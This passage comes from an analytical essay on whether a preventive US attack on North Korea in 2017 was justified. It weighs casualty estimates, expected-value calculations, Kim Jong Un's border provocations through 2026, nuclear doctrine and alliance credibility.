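Journalists most often repeated McInnis and colleagues' estimate of 30,000 to 300,000 dead in the first days, even if North Korea used only conventional weapons. They took this range from published estimates rather than modelling a war themselves, and acknowledged that some of those estimates also counted chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. They said the range was wide because it was uncertain how long the fighting would last, which weapons North Korea would use, how well civilians could get away, and whether China or Russia would join in. Dumont declined to give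 even a rough number. Global News' *U.S. would have to invade North Korea to destroy its nuclear program* (2017) reports him as writing that the toll would depend on the weapons used, how much warning people had to reach shelters, and how quickly allied forces could hit back.

The high conventional estimates were based mainly on the artillery near the border. Bolan quoted a figure of 5,000 to 6,000 guns and rocket launchers within range of greater Seoul, and McInnis and colleagues cited a belief that North Korea could fire 10,000 rounds a minute at the city. Cavazos (2012), in *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*, analysed the shelling more carefully and estimated around 30,000 dead.

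In *Lost Seoul?*, Anderson and Press (2025) reached a far lower estimate. They first counted the weapons that could hit the city itself. North Korea has more than 21,000 artillery pieces, but most lack the range. The exceptions are a heavy gun called the Koksan and a large rocket launcher, and North Korea has about 432 of each. Allowing for those deployed elsewhere or out of order, Anderson and Press assumed that 162 of each could fire on Seoul.

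They then estimated how many people each round would kill. From cases such as the German bombing of Britain and the siege of Sarajevo, they concluded that walls and buildings protect people better than most forecasts assume. To be cautious, they roughly doubled the deadliness those cases suggested, and assumed that an exploding round kills a tenth of the people within ten metres. That area, about 314 square metres, would contain about ten people in one of Seoul's denser districts, where some 32,000 people live per square kilometre. Each round would therefore kill about one person until people took cover in stairwells and basements. Killing 100,000 people before then would take about 100,000 exploding rounds.

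In the scenario that Anderson and Press thought most plausible, North Korea attacks during a crisis, and a quarter of its rounds fail to explode. The first volleys kill more than 2,000 people almost at once. Ten minutes later, South Korean and American rocket launchers begin destroying the North Korean positions. By the time the surviving launchers have reloaded, more than half an hour after the first shots, most people are under cover. About 2,600 people die in total. A surprise attack by an unexpectedly competent North Korean army kills about 4,600. If the allies strike first, the toll falls to between 700 and 1,100.

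When Anderson and Press varied 35 of their assumptions at once, 90 per cent of the results for the crisis scenario fell between 470 and 3,887 deaths. Their estimate depends most on how deadly each round is, and a 50 per cent larger lethal radius would more than double the toll. A 2020 RAND Corporation study estimated that an hour's shelling would kill roughly 6,600 to 10,700 people and injure many more. Even RAND's estimate is far below the figures common in 2017.

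Their result does not apply directly to 2017, because they modelled the forces of 2024, when South Korea had better rocket launchers. Some military planners in 2017 expected to need days to silence the guns. Slower counterfire would have meant more volleys, though mostly against people already in shelters. A more serious limitation is that the model covers only high explosives landing on Seoul. It leaves out soldiers, people in towns nearer the border, and victims of chemical weapons, which North Korea probably had in large amounts.

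The study suggests that advocates of toleration relied too heavily on the threat from North Korean artillery. In August 2017 Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist, said there was no military solution until somebody could show him that ten million people in Seoul would not die from conventional weapons in the first half hour. North Korea's conventional forces could not have killed anywhere near that many people so quickly. But this weakness helps McMaster's case less than it might seem to because, as Anderson and Press themselves conclude, a North Korean leader who was rapidly losing his artillery would have more reason to use his nuclear weapons.

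In October 2017, 38 North published a model of the death toll from a nuclear war. It assumes that Kim, under attack, would fire all 25 of his warheads at Seoul and Tokyo, keeping none for military targets or bargaining, and that 20 to 80 per cent of them would explode over their targets. With yields of 15 to 25 kilotons, which experts then attributed to the arsenal, between 400,000 and 2 million people would die. With yields of up to 250 kilotons, in line with the highest estimates for the September test, the range would be 1.3 to 3.8 million. The model counts only residents killed by blast and assumes that none have taken shelter. Fallout would add to the toll, while shelters or firing at air bases instead would reduce it.

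Even the low end of that range is alarming, because it corresponds to about five explosions, and a flawless strike on 20 of 25 warheads would have left five. More recently, researchers at Nagasaki University and the Nautilus Institute simulated nuclear war between the United States and North Korea and estimated up to 2.1 million deaths within a few months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Up to 2.1 Million Deaths if North Korea and the US Use Nuclear Weapons*.

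Rice's range is therefore reasonable for a war in which Kim used nuclear weapons, or perhaps chemical weapons on a large scale. It looks high for a short conventional war, but nobody could promise that an attack on Kim's nuclear arsenal would stay short and conventional. In Arms Control Wonk's *A Third War in Sixteen Years?*, Michael Krepon, a veteran arms-control analyst, wrote that the war would be folly unless the Pentagon could assure that American forces would prevent any nuclear explosion and avoid heavy casualties.

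### Do attacks on nuclear programmes buy time?

Even a successful attack might only have delayed the programme. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War, found that the results were modest, with some attacks delaying a programme and others achieving little. They also found that states tend to attack, or consider it, when they feel gravely threatened by the country seeking the bomb. Until the attacks on Iran in 2025, the best-known cases were the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the American air campaign against Iraq in 1991.

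People who favour such attacks often cite Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, since Iraq never got the bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, concluded that the raid led Iraq to pursue one more seriously. The French-built reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Before the raid, Iraq was drifting towards the option of building a bomb but had no serious programme to do so. Afterwards Saddam Hussein ordered a secret effort to enrich uranium, with far more money and people, and by 1991 it had brought him close to a weapon. Defenders of the raid can reply that this effort had still not produced a bomb after ten years, when the Gulf War interrupted it, and that Syria did not rebuild the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007.

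North Korea in 2017 was a harder target than Iraq or Syria had been. Each of those countries lost a reactor it could not easily replace, and neither had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. North Korea was at a similar stage in 1994, when its programme depended on a reactor and a plutonium plant at one known site, Yongbyon, and the Clinton administration seriously considered bombing the site. By 2017 North Korea could also enrich uranium in ordinary-looking buildings, and it had carried out six nuclear tests. Bombing could not remove what its engineers had learned. To stop them from rebuilding, the United States would have had to occupy the country, install a different government, or be ready to bomb again every few years.

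### How likely would deterrence have to be to fail?

War could still have been the better choice if deterrence was likely enough to fail, and a simple calculation shows how likely that would have to be. Let C be the number of people an attack would kill, q the chance that it would end the threat, P the chance that deterrence would otherwise fail, and L the number who would die if it did. Without an attack, the expected loss is P × L. An attack removes a share q of that loss at a price of C, so it saves lives on balance only if

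C < q × P × L

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the attack would kill 1 million people, its chance of success is 0.7, and a later nuclear war would kill 5 million. Then P must be greater than 1 ÷ (0.7 × 5), or about 29 per cent. Spread evenly over thirty years, that is about 1.1 per cent a year. The table varies one input at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of failure over 30 years must exceed | Equivalent yearly risk |
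|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 29% | 1.1% |
| The attack kills 300,000 | 9% | 0.3% |
| The attack kills 2 million | 57% | 2.8% |
| Its chance of success is 0.9 | 22% | 0.8% |
| Its chance of success is 0.3 | 67% | 3.6% |
| A later war kills 2 million | 71% | 4.1% |
| A later war kills 10 million | 14% | 0.5% |

The starting case does not require an absurdly high risk of war to justify the attack. On these numbers, somebody who thought the yearly risk of nuclear war in Korea was 2 per cent would have to favour it. An advocate of prevention could add that a later war would probably kill more people as the arsenal grew, so an even lower risk would justify attacking.

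The table makes the attack look better than it should, because its inputs are not independent. An attack that missed some of the warheads would be less likely to end the threat and more likely to provoke a nuclear reply, so a low q goes with a high C. If the attack would kill 2 million people and had a 0.3 chance of success, it would be expected to kill more people than it saved, even if deterrence were certain to fail.

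The formula also treats success as permanent. If a successful attack bought only five years, as Robert Johnson had expected of an attack on China's plants, the risk of nuclear war in those five years would have to exceed 29 per cent to justify it, or about 6.5 per cent a year. Even this threshold favours the case for attacking. At that level of annual risk, there would still be about a four-in-five chance of nuclear war in the 25 years after the programme recovered, so most of the deaths avoided would only be postponed.

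The sum counts every life equally, which governments seldom do. Most of the dead in a war in 2017 would have been Koreans and perhaps Japanese, while the later attack that McMaster feared would have killed Americans. That August, Senator Lindsey Graham said Trump had told him that if thousands died, they would die "over there". A president who thinks this way sets C far too low. American civilians were at risk too, since at least 100,000 lived in South Korea. The published estimates mostly leave out North Koreans, who would also have died in large numbers. McInnis and colleagues noted that most South Koreans opposed a strike, and warned that the alliances might not survive if Washington decided alone to attack and many Koreans or Japanese died. A preventive war might therefore have separated the United States from its allies, which is what McMaster was trying to stop Kim from doing.

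Nobody knows P, so the calculation cannot settle the argument, but it does show that doubt about Kim's rationality was not enough to justify war. An advocate of war had to think the risk was fairly high and be confident that the attack would work and that its effects would last.

### Did pressure short of war work?

Trump never had to choose, because Kim offered to talk at the start of 2018. In his New Year speech, Kim boasted of a nuclear button on his desk but also offered to send a team to the Winter Olympics in South Korea that February. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, took up the offer, and in March his envoys went to Washington with an invitation from Kim to meet, which Trump accepted. In April Kim announced that he was halting nuclear and ICBM tests, and in May North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site in front of foreign journalists, but not inspectors.

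Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June 2018 and signed a short statement. In it Trump promised security guarantees, and Kim promised to work towards "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". The statement set no timetable and did not define the phrase, whose meaning the two sides had never agreed on. The Americans meant that North Korea would disarm. The North Koreans had said that March, as Bandow reported, that they would consider giving up their weapons only if the United States removed the military threat to them, which could mean anything from cancelling exercises to ending the alliance with South Korea. After the meeting Trump suspended large exercises with South Korea.

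The difference became clear at their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the facilities at Yongbyon in return for relief from the most damaging United Nations sanctions of the previous three years. Trump wanted more than Yongbyon because American intelligence agencies believed that North Korea was enriching uranium elsewhere, and the two men left without an agreement. North Korea resumed short-range missile tests that May. At the end of the year Kim said that he no longer felt bound by his pause in long-range tests. He ended it on 24 March 2022 with an ICBM that flew higher than any the country had fired before, though the pause in nuclear tests lasted longer. The Congressional Research Service later noted in a briefing that Kim had repeatedly rejected talks on denuclearisation.

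Supporters of Trump's policy credit pressure with getting Kim to negotiate, and the timing gives them some support. Brookings' *North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Programs* (2018) describes how the missile tests of 2017 sped up sanctions and led the administration to consider military measures. Graham put the chance of war at 30 per cent that December. China, which accounted for about 90 per cent of North Korea's trade, enforced the new sanctions more strictly than earlier ones, and its imports from North Korea fell by almost nine-tenths in 2018. Kim's main demand in Hanoi was relief from sanctions, which is the best evidence that they hurt.

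The other reading is that Kim came to talks because he had finished the weapons work he needed to do. He declared his nuclear force complete after the ICBM test of 29 November 2017, and when he announced the pause in testing the following April, he said further tests were unnecessary. His official policy had been to develop nuclear weapons and the economy together, and he now said the weapons effort had succeeded and he would concentrate on the economy. On this reading, he gave up tests he did not need for the time being and received in return a suspension of military exercises and a meeting with a sitting American president, which neither his father nor his grandfather had obtained. The toughest sanctions were also only months old when he made his offer. Bandow doubted that hardship alone would change the regime's course, because half a million or more North Koreans had starved in the late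 1990s without any visible effect on its policy.

The two readings are compatible. Kim could stop testing because he had a weapon that might reach the United States, and he wanted to talk partly because sanctions were expensive. The threats of war may have worked mainly on Moon, who was desperate to prevent a war on his own territory and did much to bring the two leaders together. Pressure did not produce disarmament, and Kim's offer in Hanoi suggests that he was willing to trade away part of the programme but not the weapons. Pressure did help to produce, without a war, a pause of more than four years in ICBM tests, which is close to the delay that Johnson had expected from bombing China's plants. But North Korea kept making material for warheads throughout the pause, and a successful attack would have interrupted that production.

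## Has Kim Jong Un proved too reckless to deter?

The case for attacking North Korea in 2017 depended on how likely deterrence was to fail, and McMaster thought it would probably fail because of Kim Jong Un himself. People who call Kim reckless may mean that he is irrational, cruel, prone to taking risks, or badly informed. Only some of these faults would stop deterrence from working.

Threats cannot deter a ruler who is irrational in the strict sense, and they do little to deter one who cares about something more than his own survival. Cruelty does not rule out deterrence, but it shows how little a ruler values other people's lives, which affects what his enemies should threaten. Kim might accept the deaths of a great many North Koreans, yet he could still fear for his own life and rule.

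The effect of risk-taking depends on the size of the attack. Suppose a ruler expects to gain G from an attack and to lose L if the enemy retaliates, and puts the chance of retaliation at q. If he judges by the average outcome, he attacks when G is greater than q × L, and a gambler attacks at somewhat worse odds. For a nuclear strike on an American city, q is close to 1 and L is everything he has, so even a gambler should hold back. For a torpedo fired at night that takes investigators weeks to trace, the chance of ruinous retaliation is small. A taste for risk therefore leads mainly to limited attacks, and one of those could start a war.

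A sane and even cautious ruler can misjudge what his enemy will do if he is badly informed. He may think that the enemy won't retaliate against an attack when it will, or that the enemy is about to strike when it is not. Deterrence can then fail even if he reasons well from what he believes.

McMaster's list on ABC was mostly about cruelty, including the murder of a member of Kim's family with nerve agent in a public airport. Critics such as The American Conservative answered that the United States had deterred brutal nuclear-armed regimes before. The obvious examples are Stalin, whose police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and Mao.

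That reply is right about nuclear attack but understates the risk of war. In 1950 Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea by Kim's grandfather, Kim Il Sung, after concluding that the Americans would probably not fight to defend it. Mao then sent hundreds of thousands of troops against American forces, although the United States had the bomb and China did not. Stalin and Kim Il Sung were sane but misjudged Washington, whose secretary of state had publicly left South Korea outside the line that American forces would automatically defend. Dictators like these avoided attacks that they knew the United States would answer with full force, but bad information still led them into a war that killed millions.

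### Attacks from 2010 to 2017

In March 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. Investigators from South Korea and four other countries blamed a North Korean submarine, but North Korea denied it. That November North Korea fired about 170 artillery rounds at Yeonpyeong, an island near the disputed sea border, killing four South Koreans and injuring 19, according to the German broadcaster DW. Kim's father still ruled, and Kim had first appeared in public as heir that September, so the attacks are better evidence about the regime he inherited than about him.

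South Korean marines fired back within minutes, and the shooting ended the same afternoon. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that South Korea had planned a much heavier reply with aircraft and artillery, and that American officials spent days urging restraint. In December the South held a live-fire exercise on the island. The North had threatened to retaliate but did not, saying the exercise was not worth a reaction. It backed down when the South was prepared, but American pressure had helped limit the fighting a month earlier.

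The first comparable crisis under Kim himself came in August 2015, when mines maimed two South Korean soldiers on patrol. DW's *South Korea accuses North over landmines* reported that the United Nations Command, the American-led body that oversees the 1953 armistice, had concluded that North Korean troops planted the mines recently and deliberately along a known patrol route. North Korea denied it, and Seoul resumed loudspeaker propaganda broadcasts across the border after an 11-year break, according to Fox News. The two armies then exchanged artillery fire, and Kim put his front-line units on a war footing. After long talks, North Korea expressed regret for the soldiers' injuries and Seoul switched off the loudspeakers.

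In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, Kim's elder half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died within the hour. The women said North Korean agents had told them it was a television prank. McMaster had this killing in mind, but it supports the opposite view of Kim at least as well. China or defectors might have put Kim Jong Nam, an exiled elder son of the last ruler, in Kim's place, so a ruler intent on keeping power had a motive to kill him. It was still a remarkable risk, because the agents used a banned chemical weapon in a crowded terminal, in one of the few countries that admitted North Koreans without visas. Malaysia expelled the ambassador, and the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism. No country attacked North Korea in response, as Kim had probably expected.

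He was also careful at the height of the nuclear crisis. Two days after the "fire and fury" remark, North Korean generals described a plan to fire four missiles into the sea 30 to 40 km from Guam. On 15 August state media reported that Kim had reviewed the plan and would watch the Americans a little longer. In the following weeks he fired two missiles over northern Japan, which was provocative, but he fired none towards Guam.

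### Incidents from 2018 to 2026

Summit diplomacy kept the border quiet through 2018 and most of 2019. The main incidents of the next few years followed a pattern.

| Date | What North Korea did | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Its troops hit a South Korean guard post with machine-gun fire, perhaps by accident | South Korea fired back; nobody was hurt |
| June 2020 | It blew up the empty liaison office that the South had paid for at Kaesong | Kim suspended further military steps a week later |
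| September 2020 | Its soldiers shot dead a South Korean fisheries official adrift in northern waters | Kim sent an apology within days |
| November 2022 | It fired a missile that fell 26 km south of the sea border | South Korea fired three missiles into the sea to the north |
| December 2022 | It sent five drones into the South, one as far as Seoul | South Korea sent drones north in reply |
| January 2024 | It fired about 200 shells into the sea near Yeonpyeong | Islanders took shelter; South Korea fired into the sea as well |

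The Cheonan and Yeonpyeong attacks killed 50 South Koreans in 2010. The fisheries official appears to be the only South Korean whom northern forces killed in the incidents since 2018. If the regime had grown bolder as its arsenal grew, deaths should have risen. But South Korea's change of orders after 2010, which let local commanders hit back hard without waiting for permission, may also help explain the drop.

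In the summer of 2024, North Korea sent balloons full of rubbish into the South, and the South made loudspeaker broadcasts. James Madison University's *North Korean Troops Suffer Landmine Casualties in DMZ* (2024) also recorded that northern soldiers briefly crossed the border and South Korean troops fired warning shots. That October, North Korea accused the South's military of flying drones over Pyongyang at least three times to drop leaflets, as The Star's *North Korea blames South's military for drone intrusion* (2024) reported. A year later, South Korean prosecutors charged former president Yoon Suk Yeol with ordering such flights to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. Yoon denied it. At the time, Kim put artillery units on alert and blew up roads on his own side of the border but did not fire, even though, if the prosecutors are right, a South Korean president was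 trying to provoke him.

Another dispute over drones ended almost courteously. *South Korea denies North Korea's drone infiltration claims* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that when North Korea complained of new flights in January 2026, Seoul's defence ministry said its forces had not flown the drones but that civilians might have. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) later described allegations that South Korean officers had been involved in four flights. When President Lee Jae Myung expressed regret in April, Kim's sister and spokeswoman, Kim Yo Jong, called it "very fortunate and wise", according to *North Korea welcomes Seoul regret over drones as 'wise'* (Fatimah, 2026).

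The land border became more dangerous later that year. The Military Demarcation Line runs through a Demilitarised Zone four kilometres wide that separates the two armies. Since 2024 North Korean troops have been building fences and roads and laying minefields in the zone, and they keep straying over the line. Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots after DPRK troops cross* (2026) reported 17 crossings in 2025. The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026) reported roughly 20 in August 2026, 30 in September, 30 in October and 10 in November.

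On 21 September a mine blast injured three officers, two of them critically, as South Korean troops cleared a route for United Nations Command inspectors. Ahn (2026) reported in *Seoul says DMZ blast was highly likely caused by North Korean mine* that investigators had found material resembling parts of North Korean mines. A week after the blast, the investigators could not tell whether North Korean soldiers had planted the mine recently or an old one had shifted. The United Nations Command later determined that a North Korean mine south of the line had violated the armistice. Pyongyang denied responsibility.

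North Korea also kept moving its red line. In late September it threatened to retaliate for direct fire at its soldiers or rounds landing on its side. It then warned against an intrusion of even a millimetre, and by mid-October it was calling warning shots a threat (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul dismisses Pyongyang's criticism of border warning shots as 'groundless'*). South Korea's standing orders require warning shots whenever northern soldiers cross, so an ordinary crossing now leads to what the North calls a threat. Hong Min, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, told Bahk that Pyongyang wanted to discourage southern troops from responding while it finished the fortifications before winter. Hong added that the change raised the risk of a clash even if those troops followed their usual procedures.

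Kim Yo Jong counted 201 warning shots between 1 August and 17 October, and South Korean officers said their own figure was similar. None of the shots led to a reported firefight, which is fairly good evidence that soldiers on both sides are under control. But each time, a frightened soldier or a badly aimed shot could have killed someone.

Throughout these years Kim has seemed to take risks and then watch how the other side responds. He prefers acts that he can deny or that are too small to justify a war, and he has repeatedly stopped or apologised when they went further than he wanted. An irrational leader would be unlikely to stop so often at such convenient points. But this approach depends on Kim correctly guessing how much the other side will tolerate.

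### War by mistake

A war could also begin without either government wanting one, for example through a misunderstanding at the border. According to SpaceWar, a South Korean official explained in November 2025 that many of the signs put up under the armistice to mark the demarcation line had disappeared, so North Korean soldiers may often not know that they have crossed it. CNAS's *North Korea’s Provocations, Power Plays, and Shifting Alliances* (2025) noted that the two governments had no channels left for resolving such misunderstandings, and Euronews' *North Korea fires missiles as South seeks border talks* (2026) reported that Pyongyang had not replied to Seoul's latest request for military talks.

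The most alarming accounts of a near-war concern 2017. Many come from the journalist Bob Woodward, who relied heavily on interviews with officials, some of whom had reason to claim they had prevented a catastrophe. According to The Japan Times (2020), Woodward wrote that Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, feared a nuclear war that would "incinerate a couple million people". *Trump’s year of living dangerously*, in the Washington Examiner, recounted that Mattis slept in his gym clothes to save time if a missile was on its way, and that Trump had authorised him to shoot one down. NK News took Woodward to mean that the United States had reviewed plans to use as many as 80 nuclear weapons on North Korea, but his sentence can also refer to a North Korean attack on that scale. Woodward also reported that the Pentagon had updated its plans for striking North Korea's leadership.

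Contingency plans and anxious officials are normal in a crisis and don't show that war was near. A tweet that Trump drafted but never sent is better evidence. It announced that the families of American troops in South Korea would leave. According to Stars and Stripes (2018), Woodward told CBS that the tweet went unsent because North Korea had made clear through a back channel that it would see an evacuation as a sign that an attack was coming.

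Trump returned to the idea at the start of 2018. Salon (2018), drawing on Patrick Radden Keefe's reporting, wrote that he asked for plans to evacuate some 200,000 American civilians, and that McMaster's staff began to prepare them before Mattis and John Kelly, the chief of staff, stepped in. His motive remains unclear. A former senior official told CNN (2018) that Trump wanted to show Mattis and the generals that he was serious about studying military options. If so, Kim might have gone to war over an evacuation that Trump intended as a signal to the Pentagon.

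Poor equipment could make such a mistake more likely. On 23 September 2017 American bombers flew up North Korea's east coast, farther north than any had gone that century. South Korean intelligence officials told members of parliament that the North seemed not to have noticed them in time. Two days later North Korea's foreign minister claimed a right to shoot down American bombers even outside its airspace. A government that struggles to detect aircraft may miss a real attack or mistake an exercise for one. American systems fail too. On 13 January 2018 the authorities in Hawaii mistakenly warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct the error.

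In these cases the threat of retaliation does little to deter, because a ruler who believes the attack has begun expects to be punished anyway. Reassurance and reliable communication matter more, so Rice's advice to calm the rhetoric suited this danger better than McMaster's public talk of preventive war.

### The 2022 law and plans to kill the leadership

In September 2022 North Korea replaced its 2013 law on nuclear weapons with a more detailed one. Under the new law, according to *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022), Kim alone decides on nuclear use. But if an enemy attack endangers his command of the weapons, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan drawn up in advance. He may also use nuclear weapons when he judges that a deadly attack on important strategic targets is coming, or to take the initiative in a war. Davenport concluded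 that such loose wording would permit a pre-emptive strike, even on a country without nuclear weapons. North Korean forces have since simulated nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026).

The law was partly a response to South Korean plans. South Korea's Kill Chain strategy is to destroy the North's missiles and command system if it suspects an imminent attack, and a companion plan for "massive punishment and retaliation" targets the North's leadership. Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use* noted that the law's clause on pre-emption apparently refers to Kill Chain. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* traced North Korea's talk of "preempting preemption" and automatic retaliation to the South's public threats against the North's leaders since at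 least 2016.

Threatening Kim personally makes sense before a war, because he values his life most. Once missiles are landing on his headquarters, the same threat may convince him that he is already finished, giving him more reason to use nuclear weapons early.

If Kim arranges for others to launch after his death, he has less reason to fire early, since killing him would no longer save his enemies from retaliation. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders similar authority in the 1950s for much the same reason, and the Soviet Union later built a semi-automatic system, so the idea is not limited to reckless regimes. But the arrangement also leaves the decision to officers who may know little about what is happening. If a cyber attack or a conventional strike cuts their line to Pyongyang, they must guess whether Kim is dead. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy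 Laws* judged that the new clauses would greatly increase the risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, saw some benefit in North Korea openly stating its conditions for nuclear use, which outsiders had known less about before, but she too worried about automation at lower levels of command.

Kim may never have given up personal control of the weapons. The constitution revised in March 2026 gives him command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate their use to a nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) pointed out that missile units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with headquarters, which gives him a practical reason to delegate, but found it unclear whether he would. 38 North's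 *Quick Take* (2026) said the provision probably just made existing war plans public. The provision works as a threat whether or not he has delegated control, as long as his enemies cannot be sure. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reported that the government put the text online that November, after keeping the constitution offline since March 2024.

American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026, which has probably made Kim more fearful. Iran fought on under other commanders. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* argued that North Korea has no institutions that could take over in this way, and that Kim may therefore lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. If he died in a war, there might be nobody with the authority to call off the retaliation.

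The attack on Iran followed about a month of visible American reinforcement. The 38 North analysis of its lessons suggests that Pyongyang will be quicker to see a build-up near Korea as the prelude to an attack, and may move its mobile missiles out of their shelters earlier in a crisis to protect them. American or South Korean commanders could mistake that dispersal for preparations to fire. Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can arise even when both sides are rational.

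### What nine quiet years show

North Korea has not used a nuclear weapon in the nine years since the crisis of 2017. How much that proves depends on which claim about Kim we are testing. If the chance of nuclear use is p each year, the chance of nine years without it is (1 − p)⁹.

| Yearly risk of nuclear use | Chance of nine quiet years | Chance of nuclear use in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
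| 1% | 91% | 26% |
| 3% | 76% | 60% |
| 10% | 39% | 96% |
| 30% | 4% | more than 99.9% |

Anyone who put the yearly risk at 30 per cent in 2017 was almost certainly wrong, unless the world has been very lucky since. Suppose a cautious observer had then considered 30 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely to be the true figure. After nine quiet years, that observer should consider 1 per cent about 23 times as likely as 30 per cent. Strong claims that Kim could not be deterred therefore look much less plausible now.

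The same nine years without nuclear war hardly help to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think the lower one only about 1.2 times as likely as the higher. Yet over thirty years, the chance of nuclear war is roughly one in four at 1 per cent a year and three in five at 3 per cent. This difference also matters most for the choice made in 2017, because the illustrative attack that would have killed a million people saved lives on balance only if the yearly risk was above about 1.1 per cent. Nine years is too short a period to show whether it was. Counting from December 2011, when Kim took power, gives fifteen years. A 10 per cent yearly risk then looks less plausible, since it would leave only a 21 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long, but the longer record hardly changes the plausibility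 of the smaller figures.

The formula also assumes that every year is equally dangerous. The risk was surely higher in the autumn of 2017 than during the summits of 2018, and one bad week may carry more risk than several calm years. In 2018 the two governments were talking and clearing mines from parts of the border, but by the end of 2026 North Korean troops were laying new ones and nobody in Pyongyang was answering the hotline. The average risk since 2017 may therefore be a poor guide to the risk now.

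## Have the weapons let North Korea coerce South Korea or split its alliance?

Nuclear coercion means using nuclear threats to extract concessions or change the status quo. Such threats may work even if the weapons are never fired, so nine years without nuclear use are poor evidence about coercion. McMaster's warning about blackmail, unlike his doubts about Kim's judgement, still applies if Kim is entirely rational.

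### Jeffrey's case for prevention

In *What If H.R. McMaster Is Right About North Korea?*, James Jeffrey (2018), a former American ambassador to Turkey and Iraq, argued the point more carefully than McMaster did on television. Jeffrey doubted the usual explanation for why Kim was taking such risks to build missiles that could reach America, which was that he wanted to deter an American attack and avoid Saddam Hussein's fate. He suspected that people liked this explanation because it was reassuring. Kim could already deter an invasion with his conventional forces and the nuclear weapons he had, and Jeffrey thought nobody in their right mind would invade North Korea anyway. The last American invasion, in October 1950, had brought China into the war and led to a terrible defeat. Since then the United States had cut its ground forces in the South, withdrawn its battlefield nuclear weapons and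 negotiated repeatedly.

Jeffrey concluded that the ICBMs were probably meant to help Kim take over the South. Unification on the North's terms had long been official policy, and Kim's grandfather had sacrificed perhaps a million Koreans for it. The obstacle was the American promise to defend the South. Once Kim could hit American cities, a president facing a North Korean invasion, or the threat of one, would have three bad choices. He could abandon South Korea, defend it and risk a huge number of American deaths, or leave China to restrain Pyongyang, after which South Korea and Japan would gradually come under China's influence. Jeffrey thought a preventive strike on North Korea, which he called pre-emptive, might be less risky than any of these, and so might a threat to strike that frightened China into acting.

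Kim's decision to build an ICBM does not reveal his motive, because the missile is useful both for deterring an attack and for keeping the Americans out of a war over the South. He could want ICBMs purely for protection even though he could already devastate Seoul. Without them, an American president could attack expecting the retaliation to fall on Koreans and Japanese, and by Lindsey Graham's account Trump had found some comfort in that. Jeffrey himself argued that Kim had no reason to fear an invasion, but then defended thinking about a strike.

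Jeffrey thought Washington could take the danger seriously without going to war. He suggested returning battlefield nuclear weapons to Korea or nearby, and helping Japan and South Korea acquire long-range conventional missiles or, in an extreme case, nuclear weapons. Washington could balance these steps with a "temporary" deal that stopped the missiles able to reach America but accepted in practice that Kim kept some nuclear capability. The deal would have given McMaster what he cared about most but required him to tolerate the rest of the arsenal.

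### Would Washington risk Seattle for Seoul?

Extended deterrence was fairly easy to believe in the early 1950s, when the Soviet Union could do little damage to American cities. President Eisenhower planned to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons. By the 1960s the Soviets could retaliate with their own, and Charles de Gaulle, the French president, did not believe that Americans would sacrifice their cities for European ones. Jeffrey raises the same doubt about Korea, borrowing the analyst Mira Rapp-Hooper's question of whether the United States would risk Seattle to defend Seoul.

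NATO never fully solved this problem. It added ground troops and kept battlefield nuclear weapons near the front, and some of those weapons could be fired only if both Washington and the host country agreed. In the chaos of an invasion, nobody could be sure that the fighting would stay non-nuclear, even if the American president wanted it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. An aggressor who doubts that a president would choose to lose Seattle still has to worry about starting a war that nobody can control. But the same loss of control could turn a minor clash into a nuclear war.

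The promise does not have to be fully believable to deter Kim. Suppose he values control of the South at a quarter of what he would lose if his regime fell, and expects it to fall if the Americans fight. On average, he gains by invading only if he thinks the chance that they will fight is below 20 per cent. A 30 per cent chance should therefore be enough to stop him, though it would alarm South Koreans. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary in the 1960s, similarly reckoned that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans. Decoupling may therefore damage the alliance well before it leads Kim to attack.

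Kim's own threat is hard to believe too. If he threatened to destroy Los Angeles unless the Americans left Korea, they would have to believe that he would rather be destroyed than leave the peninsula divided. When neither side would gain by carrying out its threat, the result depends on which side cares more and will accept more risk. Kim cares more about Korea than most Americans do. But the South Koreans, who have a much larger economy and strong conventional forces, care at least as much as he does, and he would have to frighten them as well.

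### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, which means making an opponent do something it would rather not do. McMaster feared that North Korea would use its weapons for compellence. Two political scientists, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, have made the most thorough statistical case that nuclear weapons are of little use for compellence.

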